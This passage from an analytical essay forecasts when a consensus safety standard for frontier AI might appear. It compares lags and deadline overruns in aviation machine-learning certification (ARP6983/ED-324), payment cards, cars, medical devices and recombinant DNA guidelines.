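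The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. The committee first analysed, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), why existing methods don't work for machine learning. One reason is that a certifier must be able to trace each part of the software to a requirement, and nobody can trace a model's learned parameters that way. The committee then drafted a standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

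The first edition is also narrow. It covers only models that learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before installation. A later edition is to add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The first edition also stops at the middle of aviation's five assurance levels, so makers can't use it for functions whose failure could cause the worst accidents. The worst risks are the main reason people want a standard for frontier AI.

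EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is still working out its approach to AI. It took comments on the third issue of its AI concept paper until August 2026, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation.

This case doesn't give a normal lag, because certification has delayed the product. If the standard appears before the first safety-critical use in an airliner, the lag will be negative, even though work on it took at least seven years. The case does show that a committee can be slow even when all its members want the standard.

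### The cases closest to frontier AI

Aircraft and medical devices are poor matches for frontier AI because an authority has to approve them before sale. Recombinant DNA is the closest match in the kind of harm, and payment cards are the closest in the kind of company. Together they suggest a lag of 2 years 7 months to 9 years 5 months, which is June 2025 to April 2032 if counted from ChatGPT's release. But with two cases, the formula gives only a 33% chance that the next case falls within their range.

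Payment cards and cars resemble each other more than they resemble the other cases. In both, companies could sell for years without a standard, no authority was waiting for one, and the lag was a little over nine years. This slightly supports the forecast of January 2032. The two lags are within three months of each other, but that is a coincidence, since a different start date for either case would change its lag by years.

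Adding cases raises the chance that the date falls within their range, but it can also widen the range. Cars, payment cards, medical devices and recombinant DNA give a 60% chance of a date between June 2025 and April 2032. Including early aviation, represented by a 1926 law, affects the result more than any other choice in the calculation. As a fifth case, it raises the chance to 67% but extends the range to about 2045.

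The events that end each delay don't match well either. The NIH and FDA documents came from government agencies, and the card networks wrote theirs together, so none is a consensus standard from a recognised standards body. If documents like these count, the EU's code of practice should count for frontier AI, and it took two years and eight months, only a month longer than the NIH guidelines. If only consensus standards count, ISO/PAS 8800 is the only finished case left, and the formula gives 0% again.

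### Comparing overruns instead of lags

Kahneman and Tversky suggest another approach when past cases are too different to compare, which is to use a different quantity. Development projects in different technologies have very different costs, but the percentage by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable, because that percentage depends on how realistic the planners were.

For standards, the equivalent is how far a project misses its own deadline. The aviation committee's planned publication date slipped by a year, from 31 December 2025 in an earlier version of EUROCAE's page to 31 December 2026 in a later one. In between, the committee's slides from August 2025 gave June 2026. The European standard on risk management for the AI Act was still in public enquiry in November 2026, 19 months after the first deadline of the committee writing it.

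These are only two projects, and neither overrun is final. But both concern AI, and both measure the same thing, unlike the lags in the table. ISO's timetables would put the INCITS standard between December 2027 and June 2029. An overrun of 12 to 19 months would move it to between December 2028 and January 2031. This is still at least a year before the date that the car record suggests, provided the committee doesn't abandon the standard.
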